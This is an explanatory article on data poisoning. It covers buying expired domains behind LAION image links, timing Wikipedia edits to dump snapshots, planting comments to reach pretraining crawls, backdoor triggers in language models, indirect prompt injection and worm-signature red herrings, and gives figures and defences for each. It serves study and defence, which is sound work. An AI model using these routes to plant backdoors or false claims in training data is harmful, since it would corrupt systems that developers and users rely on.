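# Data Poisoning: How Outsiders Can Manipulate the Training Data and Features of Machine Learning Systems

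## What is data poisoning, and where does a learning system take in outside data?

Data poisoning is deliberately adding or changing training data so that the resulting machine learning model behaves as an attacker wants. It can affect any system that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, including most spam filters and malware detectors and all large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first known attack dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both dates come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of a classification of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

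### How a model learns from examples

A mail provider, for example, trains its spam filter on messages that users have already sorted. Each message becomes a training example with a label, "spam" or "legitimate", depending on whether the user reported it. Software then reduces the message to features, which are measurable properties the model uses to classify it, such as whether a certain word occurs, how many links the message has, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Engineers chose the features in older filters, but a modern neural network, a model made of many adjustable numbers called parameters, learns most of its features from the raw text.

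The simplest kind of spam filter is trained by counting words. Suppose the provider has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "refund" occurs in 200 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word is ten times as common in spam (20 percent against 2 percent), so the filter treats it as ten-to-one evidence that a new message is spam. The filter computes this ratio for every word in the message, multiplies the ratios together and compares the product with a threshold. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes classifier, "naive" because the multiplication treats the words as independent. Neural networks train differently, by many small changes to the parameters that each reduce the error on the examples, but they too learn only from the examples.

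This is also why poisoning works. If 180 more messages containing "refund" arrive with the label "legitimate", the word appears in 200 of 1,180 legitimate messages, and the ratio falls from ten to about 1.2. The filter has no bug and nobody has broken into any system, but the filter is now calculating the ratio from wrong data.

Vassilev and colleagues divide a model's life into a training stage, in which it learns, and a deployment stage, in which it handles new inputs. A spam filter alternates between the two, because spam changes and the provider has to keep retraining on recent mail. Anyone who can email one of the provider's users can therefore write a candidate training example. The sender controls only the text and the recipient decides the label, but someone who opens accounts with the provider can control both. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers of malware detectors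 can also submit examples, by sending files to a shared analysis service, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method assign the labels. Poisoning without control over the labels is called a clean-label attack, in which every planted example has a label that looks correct to a human checker.

### Where a language model takes in data

Outside data can enter a language model's training at more points than a spam filter's because developers train language models in stages, each on a different kind of data. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate these stages with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model.

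Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, mainly raw text from the internet. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). No person labels anything at this stage, because the correct prediction is whatever the writer put next. So the author of a web page, unlike the sender of an email, provides both the example and its label. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate by Hoffmann and colleagues that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. No staff could read that much, so developers rely on data curation, the largely automatic work of extracting text from pages, filtering it and removing duplicates.

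Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller and better set of examples, typically questions or instructions with a good answer to each. For InstructGPT, people wrote these answers.

The next source of outside data is human preferences. People compare different answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. A false comparison therefore affects the language model indirectly, by changing the reward model. Developers may recruit large numbers of people to provide both fine-tuning and preference data, and Vassilev and colleagues list both as places where poisoning can happen.

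User feedback is the last source, and the one most like the spam filter. A developer may keep ratings, corrections or whole conversations from the released product and train on them later. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. In each, attackers relied on the system continuing to update after release.

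These entry points differ in how easily an outsider can reach them and how much of the data a single contribution makes up. Almost anyone can publish a web page, but it is one page among billions. A fine-tuning set is harder to reach, but a single example makes up a far larger share of it.

### What attackers want, and how researchers measure it

An availability attack is poisoning meant to make a model worse in general. A targeted attack is poisoning meant to change the model's answers on specific inputs. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

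An availability attack on the spam filter might send so much ordinary mail to the junk folder that users switch the filter off. A targeted attack might send only one company's newsletter there. A backdoor would let through any message that carries the attacker's chosen mark, regardless of its other content. Vassilev and colleagues classify both targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, because the system keeps running and produces the output the attacker wants. In a language model, that output can be insecure code, a distorted summary, or an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse.

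Three numbers describe most experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker planted or changed. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. If a backdoored filter passes 95 of 100 spam messages that carry the trigger, the rate is 95 percent. That rate means little without the same figure for an unpoisoned filter, which might also pass some of those messages. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of untampered test cases that the model gets right.

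An availability attack is meant to lower clean accuracy, so developers can usually detect it with their normal performance checks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In a targeted or backdoor attack, the attacker wants clean accuracy to stay the same so that ordinary tests don't reveal the attack.

The poisoning rate needs more care than it tends to get. Suppose an outsider plants 100 messages in a spam filter's training set of 10,000. The rate is 1 percent. Now suppose the same person plants 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each in a language model's 11 trillion tokens:

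100 × 1,000 ÷ 11,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000009 percent

The number of planted items is the same, but the rate is about a million times lower. Which figure matters depends on how the attack scales. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, say 1 percent, the attacker of the language model must plant 110 million documents, and enlarging the training set makes the model safer. If it needs a fixed number, 100 documents are enough however large the training set grows, and the low rate doesn't protect the model. Finding out which is true of a given attack takes experiments on models of different sizes. A result that gives only one of the two figures is hard to apply to another model.

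### Who counts as an outsider

An outside actor, or outsider, is someone with no access to the developer's code, models or staff, who can act only on data that the developer later collects. Examples include spammers, website owners and editors of public encyclopedias. Unlike an outsider, an insider such as an employee who can open the training set can relabel examples directly, switch off a filter, or check whether planted material survived curation. A crowd worker whom the developer pays to compare answers is one borderline case, because the worker has a contract but may be able to influence the model only through the data.

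Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker controls rather than where the attacker works. The capabilities they list include control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at test time. They treat the inability to choose labels as a restriction that can apply in addition. In these terms, an outsider controls some of the training data, often without controlling the labels. To use a backdoor, the outsider must also get the trigger into a later input, which for a spam filter only requires sending another email.

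Supplying a tampered model is a different attack from data poisoning. Many companies build on a pretrained model from someone else, and the supplier can put a backdoor in it before handing it over. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning because the attacker controls the model itself. They use the same term for attacks on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send in changes to its parameters instead of their data.

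A supplier, unlike an outsider, runs the training, can test whether the backdoor works, and can try again if it does not. Researchers who train a backdoored model themselves have the same control. When they show that the behaviour survives later safety training, their work is evidence of how durable backdoors are, but it does not show that an outsider could have inserted one through a website.

What an attacker can do depends on knowledge of the system as well as access to it. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want, and it can assume a great deal. The 2006 and 2008 attacks were white-box, meaning that the attackers knew the training algorithm, the features, the training data and the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the most practical setting. Most outsiders are closer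 to the black-box end, although they can learn a good deal from public datasets and published training methods.

### Manipulation at training time and at use time

People often confuse data poisoning with several other attacks that also feed a system bad input but leave the trained model unchanged.

An adversarial input, or evasion attack, is an input disguised to fool a finished model, such as a spam email with a suspicious word misspelled. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. These disguises don't change how the detector treats the next page. Backdoor attacks involve both poisoning and evasion, because the attacker alters the training data and later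 the input.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. If an assistant summarises a user's mail, a stranger can send the user a message containing text that the model follows as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the text in a resource the model will read instead of prompting the model directly. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands hidden in data.

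Manipulated retrieval is closely related to data poisoning. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents when a question arrives and give them to the model. Someone who edits one of those documents to include a false figure can change the answer without giving the model any instructions.

A web page with false earnings figures is poisoned data if a developer collects it for pretraining, and manipulated retrieval if a chatbot later fetches it to answer a question. To tell the two apart, the developer can remove the page from everything the system can currently read and ask the question again, including the trigger if there is one. If the false answer disappears, the manipulation happened at use time and deleting the page has fixed it. If the answer persists, the influence is in the parameters, and the developer has to retrain or repair the model.

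Security practitioners often use "poisoning" for all of this. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of risks many companies use as checklists. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pretraining data, fine-tuning data, and embedding data, the numerical versions of text that retrieval systems commonly search. It also covers shared model files with hidden malware that runs when somebody loads them, and two of its five attack scenarios mention prompt injection. The entry also includes users who unknowingly type in confidential information that later appears in outputs.

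OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, data and model poisoning now ranks fifth and still includes embedding data, while retrieval systems that take in poisoned documents fall under a separate entry on vector and embedding weaknesses. A companion list for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and stored notes, has an entry called "Memory and Context Poisoning". Its co-lead, writing in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), says the core problem is that an agent takes in untrusted input and "carries it forward" into later work. Such an attack resembles training-time poisoning in that it can outlast the conversation in which it began, but the false material sits in a store that the operator can inspect and erase. A count of "poisoning" incidents in OWASP's sense may therefore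 include many cases in which nobody tampered with a training set.

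## How can an outsider get data into a training set?

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training data, and measures the damage that follows. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get data into a training set at all. Anyone can put up a web page and hope that a developer collects it, but the attacker can't tell which pages will end up in which dataset. The paper, which appeared at a security conference in 2024, describes two routes that need much less luck because they start from web addresses or articles that everyone knows a dataset will include.

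### Replacing what a listed address returns

Some of the largest image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research group LAION, contains more than five billion addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. LAION published only the list because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the pictures from the original sites, possibly years later, when a site may return something else. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits such changes split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

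A site's owner can swap a picture at any time. A stranger can do the same if the owner stops paying to renew the domain name, because the name then goes back on sale. The next buyer decides what every address under it returns, but cannot change the captions, which stay fixed in the list.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for images hosted on expired domains that were for sale. A buyer with $1,000 could have taken control of 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. An updated table in the same paper covers thirteen datasets and gives a range of 0.01 to 0.61 percent. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M, which lists roughly 400 million images, or COYO-700M, which lists roughly 750 million. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

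Older lists of web addresses are more exposed to an attacker who buys expired domains. About 6.5 percent of PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, was on expired domains, compared with 0.3 percent of LAION's main English list from 2022. But even a new list can contain expired domains. The makers of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains lapsed in that time. On the day the list came out, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1 percent of it for 1,000 dollars.

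This attack works only if people still use the lists to download data. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, logged every request and returned an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's addresses on those domains and at least half of the visitor's requests were for that dataset. Even by this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

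They also checked that an attacker who controls only the images can still mislead a model. They chose ten pictures for a model to misread and, for each one, replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 percent of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M. The model they trained on this copy misread six of the ten as intended. They found no sign of a real attack by this route. The one suspicious domain in the dataset they examined most closely belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement.

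### What hashes fix and what they cost

The proposed remedy for split-view poisoning is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each image beside its address. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file does. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, provided the maintainer computed the hashes before anyone tampered with the images.

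Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, and four LAION lists and the two Conceptual Captions sets (CC3M and CC12M) now come with hashes of the images. They also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already had hashes when the study began. Among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one had code to verify the hashes.

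Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop and re-encode images, so most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed in harmless ways, but a strict check rejects them all. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes that check too.

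The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that it was missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade, including three released without hashes after their paper first circulated. They added that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. That preference is defensible while nobody has found a real attack, but optional hashes, though a known and complete fix, protect only users willing to lose some data.

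In late 2023 a researcher at Stanford found that LAION-5B linked to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset. The hashes it had computed in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study also let it clean the dataset without opening any of the links. LAION compared the hashes with child-protection groups' lists of known images, removed 2,236 links, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024).

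Some newer datasets avoid the problem by including the image files themselves. *MONET* (2026) describes one such dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs, 46.3 million of them drawn from LAION's English list. Changing an image at its original address no longer affects the dataset once the image has been downloaded, but the dataset's copy preserves any swap made before then.

Lists of links are still in use. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a labelled photo collection that still comes as a file of web addresses, many of them dead. The download program caught partial files and error pages returned in place of images, but those checks wouldn't catch a different picture that downloads correctly from the same address. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is difficult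 to say how far today's image generators depend on such lists.

### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a harder target in one respect, because an attacker can't keep control of a page. Volunteers undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. But developers normally train on dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia offers instead of letting crawlers scrape the live site. If a false edit is in place when the snapshot reaches that article, it stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it on the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

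In 2022 the English Wikipedia snapshot began on fixed dates twice a month, took most of a day and went through the articles in a predictable order. An outsider could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article, to within about an hour on average. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious changes into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. They based this figure on the accuracy of their timing estimates and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors revert changes. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. Smaller Wikipedias tend to be more exposed because their snapshots are shorter and more regular. Multilingual datasets also rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

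The 6.5 percent is the share of edits that would survive if someone edited every article once at the best moment. Anyone who tried that would run into rate limits and bans. A single edit to one article, made at the best moment, would have about a one in fifteen chance of surviving.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia takes snapshots. The first is to save articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole run. Editors needed 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a randomly ordered snapshot spread over 24 hours would protect roughly 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The second is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. With a one-day hold, 10 percent of vandalism would survive, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute window. Both changes depend on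 somebody noticing the edit, which is less likely on a neglected article, in a language with few editors, or when the change looks correct to a human reader.

The snapshots have changed since, though apparently not because of poisoning. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, dropped the mid-month snapshot and began publishing a new set of exports. Its engineers recommended the new files as more stable, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. They build these files from a central table of page contents, as Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains. Another Phabricator entry describes a companion table of current pages with daily updates and automated quality checks. The standard file of current articles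 still comes from the old system.

A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances a year, but it doesn't make any one snapshot harder to predict. The 2022 estimates may not apply to the new exports, since the foundation now produces them differently.

Large users can also get data through Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service, which offers bulk copies on a schedule that the customer controls. An outsider would find that schedule harder to anticipate. The service also offers a live stream of every change. A developer who trained on that stream without a delay would take in vandalism before anyone had time to revert it.

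### Writing on other people's pages

Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for general web crawls. Nobody has a trusted original copy of the web to compute hashes from, and no editor reverts bad pages. Most text for language models also comes from crawls. In Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents, and almost everything else comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

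Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked for a route into this larger mass of text and settled on public comment sections. A commenter can add text to a page without owning the site or buying anything. What the commenter can't know is whether a crawler will visit the page, whether the software that extracts its text will keep the comments, and whether the page will pass the developer's filters. Their method, which they call HalfLife, estimates the chance that planted text gets through by multiplying three probabilities:

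P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(the page passes the filters)

Each of the last two applies only to pages that got through the stage before.

To estimate the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4 percent of them. To estimate the second, they replaced real comments in archived copies of such pages with question-and-answer texts of about 38 words, then ran the copies through the extraction software used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived in 71.9 percent of cases.

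They then applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8 percent of the pages, language checks passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of what was left. Together that is 5.5 percent, so the whole estimate is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.) Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in 2025 with 250 documents. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would need to try about 186,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134), or about 167,000 at 0.15 percent.

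Most of those 186,000 pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300 of them. Graf and colleagues point out that automated commenting can easily handle that many. Spammers have worked at such volumes for years.

The estimate is probably too generous to the attacker at the first stage. It counts every page on which the scan detected comments, including pages that no longer accept new ones. In a larger count in the same paper, only about 23 percent of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, and they passed the later stages at the same rate, the attacker would need to start with about 820,000 pages instead of 186,000. The estimate also leaves out the comments that moderators and spam filters would remove before a crawler arrived. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues posted only to copies of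 the blogging software WordPress on their own machines, so nobody has measured how many comments would last.

The paper also compares its figure with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 and finds that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia. Someone would reach that amount only by commenting on every page that allows it, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on how much text an attacker could add this way.

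Advertisements failed as a way to get text into training data, even though ad networks place them on thousands of sites without asking each owner. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, and at that point 93 percent of the slots were empty containers that a script would fill later. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but usually inside a sealed frame whose contents never become part of the page's own text. The little text that did appear came from the ad networks' software, not from advertisers.

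### What filtering and rewriting remove

The filters rejected most of the pages with planted comments, but seldom because of the comments. Pages passed at a rate of 7.2 percent with their original comments and 5.5 percent with planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and most pages with comment sections are not good enough to pass. This also explains why survival didn't rise significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had passed.

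Evidence from real websites supports this. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. Nepenthes, for example, traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated nonsense, and a service called Poison Fountain supplies fluent text and plausible code with deliberate mistakes. Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. They contained none from five other sites named on Reddit, one of them because it blocked AI crawlers.

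A page archived by Common Crawl may still be filtered out before it reaches a training set. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset made from Common Crawl, for 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze that the archive had captured in two 2025 crawls. They found one. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had passed 3 percent of archived maze pages, which predicts about one page in 36. The sample is very small, but researchers rarely check such estimates against a dataset that people use.

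Deliberately faulty code passed through filters far more often than nonsense did. The filters built for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues inspected a sample of the Poison Fountain code by hand and found defects, such as broken logic, in 66.5 percent of it. StarCoder2's training data came from public code repositories, so faulty code on a website would reach such a dataset only if somebody uploaded it to a repository.

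The share of Poison Fountain's prose that passed filtering ranged from 0.1 to 50.8 percent across three well-known sets of filters. That range is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 5.5 percent that Graf and colleagues measured with Dolma 3's filters alone. Most of the rejected text failed a rule about how many words contain letters, which removes genuine technical documentation even more often.

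Some developers go beyond filtering and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text that has already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| What the planted text contains | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |
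| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the harmful content |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |

Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but a poor one against propaganda, because the model is supposed to preserve a paragraph's meaning, including any false claims made in ordinary English.

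Graf and colleagues suggest defences that rely more on where text came from than on how it reads. Developers could strip comments before filtering or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls of a page to flag newly added user text. Stripping all comments would also discard a lot of genuine discussion, so developers seem more likely to adopt the separate filter. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating repetitive comments.

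### Labels, uploaded datasets and user reports

Researchers have measured the remaining routes less thoroughly, and most of them lead to smaller datasets. A crowd worker who labels pictures controls the label but not the picture, the reverse of someone who buys a lapsed domain. If the developer gives each picture to several workers and takes the majority answer, one dishonest worker has little effect unless others join in. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines how to audit labels when an attacker can plant a backdoor through the labels alone.

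Contractors who write complete training examples control both the question and the answer, which makes each contribution more powerful. But they are easier to trace, because the developer pays them and can record who wrote what.

Anyone can upload a finished dataset to a public hosting site. The uploader controls everything in it, but a developer must then choose to use it. Developers also build new datasets from popular ones. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely downloaded the billion-image LAION lists whole and mostly used them as a source for smaller collections. The earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained partly on one of these collections, LAION-Aesthetics. Someone who changes a picture at a web address on a LAION list can therefore affect developers who have never looked at that list.

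Anyone with an account can submit user reports. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit users on both sides of the argument over AI used reporting and voting tools against each other. They were trying to influence moderation, but on a platform that trains its filters on user reports, the same campaign would also add false labels to the training data. Each report normally has little effect, so an attacker needs many accounts or many allies. A platform can make this harder by giving less weight to reports from new accounts and from accounts whose past reports were wrong.

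## How can outsiders shape the features a model relies on?

An outsider who gets data into a training set can change which features a model uses, as well as what it concludes from them. How this works depends on where the features come from. People choose some features, as when a bank that scores loan applicants decides to record income, debts and late payments. An applicant can't change that list but can change the values the bank records. Other features are chosen by an algorithm, which selects from hundreds of candidates the ones that best separate the classes in the training data. Anyone who supplies part of that data can influence the selection. A neural network learns its own features, so nobody has a list of them, and some may be coincidences in the data that an outsider can exploit or create.

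### Misleading a program that writes signatures

The 2006 attacks on worm signatures targeted feature selection. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and a signature is a set of byte strings that a network filter uses to recognize and block the worm. Polygraph, a system from 2005, generated signatures automatically by comparing suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic. Its simplest method built the signature from every string that all the suspicious samples shared. This worked because a worm needs certain strings to break into a computer, even if its author varies the rest.

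In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, a worm filter they had built. They showed that a worm's author can put the same useless strings in all the early copies of the worm. Polygraph can't distinguish these "red herrings" from the strings the worm needs, so it requires both to flag a worm. Later copies that leave out one red herring pass the filter. This is a clean-label attack, because every sample labelled as a worm really is one.

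In a simulation, a worm spread among a million vulnerable computers while the defender monitored 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. The worm at first infected about 1,000 computers for every sample the defender saw. Without red herrings, Polygraph needed five samples, by which time the worm had infected 4,990 computers (0.5 percent). With red herrings, Polygraph needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 330,000 computers (33 percent). The simulation favoured the defender because it assumed each new signature reached every filter instantly.

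Polygraph could also generate naive Bayes signatures, which work like the spam filter described earlier. Red herrings don't defeat these signatures, because Polygraph sets the threshold by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic, where the added strings never appear. The method fails if the added strings also occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. Newsome and colleagues point out that spam filters have the same weakness. If spammers use words common in job offers, the filter must either block some real job offers or let the spam through.

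In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues misled Polygraph, a system that generates worm signatures, by having a worm send harmless decoy messages alongside each copy of itself. The software that collects suspicious traffic stores both the worm and the decoys. Polygraph's makers had reported that it still worked when 80 percent of the suspicious pool was ordinary noise. The original was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues built their own version and tested it in two sets of runs. One decoy per worm (50 percent noise) defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in 44 percent of the runs in one set and 20 percent in the other. Two decoys per worm did so in 62 and 85 percent, respectively.

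Polygraph still produced at least one usable signature in most runs at 50 percent noise. But the attack needed far less noise than the 80 percent Polygraph was supposed to withstand, which shows that a system's tolerance of random errors is a poor guide to how well it handles deliberate ones.

Both groups concluded that defenders should examine what the traffic does as well as which bytes it contains. A defender can run a sample against the vulnerable software and see which parts of it cause the break-in. This analysis excludes red herrings, which have no effect on the break-in, but it is harder to deploy than a filter that only reads traffic. Better pattern-matching can't fully solve the problem. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved limits on how quickly any pattern-matching algorithm can learn a correct signature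 when an adversary supplies samples.

### Poisoning statistical feature selection

Many systems select features with a general statistical method, such as LASSO. LASSO gives each feature a weight and looks for the weights that minimise

average of ½(prediction − label)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The first part is the error on the training examples. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. If a feature doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero and the model no longer uses the feature. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead, which makes them smaller but rarely zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

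In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues tested all three on detecting malware in PDF files. People had chosen the type of feature, the count of a PDF-format keyword in a file, and the algorithms then weighted 114 such keywords. The researchers trained each model on 300 files, tested it on 5,000, and repeated this five times with different files. They then added simulated files with keyword counts tuned to cause as many errors as possible. When these made up 20 percent of the training data (75 files), LASSO's error rate rose from 2 to 20 percent. The other two methods did slightly better.

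Feature selection broke down well before that. To measure it, Xiao and colleagues compared the highest-weighted features before and after poisoning, using a stability index:

I = (r × d − k²) ÷ (k × (d − k))

Here d is the number of candidate features, k is the number in each selection and r is the number that both selections share. With 114 candidates and selections of 30, a perfect match gives 1, while two random selections would share about eight features and give roughly 0. LASSO's index fell almost to 0 with less than 5 percent poison, or about 15 files, so its selection then overlapped with the original little more than a random one would.

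Statisticians often recommend LASSO for its robustness to random variation. Planted files instead all push the model in the same direction, and a model that depends on few features is easier to push. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression kept its ranking better because it spreads the weight over more features, so each training file matters less.

They also found that an attacker doesn't need the real training set. Attacks designed on a different 300 files from the same source worked about as well, although the simulated attacker still knew the candidate features and the algorithm. This isn't true of every problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some LASSO problems, a few planted examples can make the model select one particular "unstable" feature, but only someone who sees the data can tell which feature it is.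 Keeping a dataset private is therefore a defence in some cases, but it would have done little to protect this PDF detector.

*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) questions how far the error figures apply to other settings, because Xiao and colleagues kept λ the same however much poison they added. Developers normally choose λ from the data, so poison can change it too, and a well-chosen λ can limit some of the damage.

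### People who change their own features

People who can change their own features can influence a model's decision without touching the training set. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) gives the example of a school that learns from past data that pupils with many books at home do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

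Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features at a cost that both players know. He does so only if the cost is less than the benefit of being accepted. Jury wins if the decision is right for Contestant's original features.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising the score by a point costs 0.02. An applicant will then raise their score by at most 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 points. If the bank sets the cutoff at 600, everyone who starts at 550 or above can reach it, although someone at exactly 550 only breaks even. If it sets the cutoff at 650, only people who start at 600 or above can reach it, and these are the people the bank wanted to lend to.

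The higher bar burdens applicants the bank wanted to approve all along. Someone with an honest score of 620 must now buy 30 points, at a cost of 0.6, to get a loan they already deserved. The correction also assumes that points cost everyone the same. An applicant with an honest score of 620 who pays 0.04 a point can afford only 25 points and misses the 650 bar. Another applicant who pays 0.01 a point can reach it from 550.

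Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on one value assigned to the starting point and another assigned to the end point, as it does with books or credit points. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small adjustment would improve them. No efficient algorithm can find even these unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

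A bank could try to keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. The bank could also audit applicants. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), models of this kind have left out the risk of an audit. Suppose the bank in the example audits one applicant in ten and imposes a penalty worth 5 for faked points. The expected penalty for faking is then 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to spend on points and cuts the most an applicant would fake from 50 points to 25.

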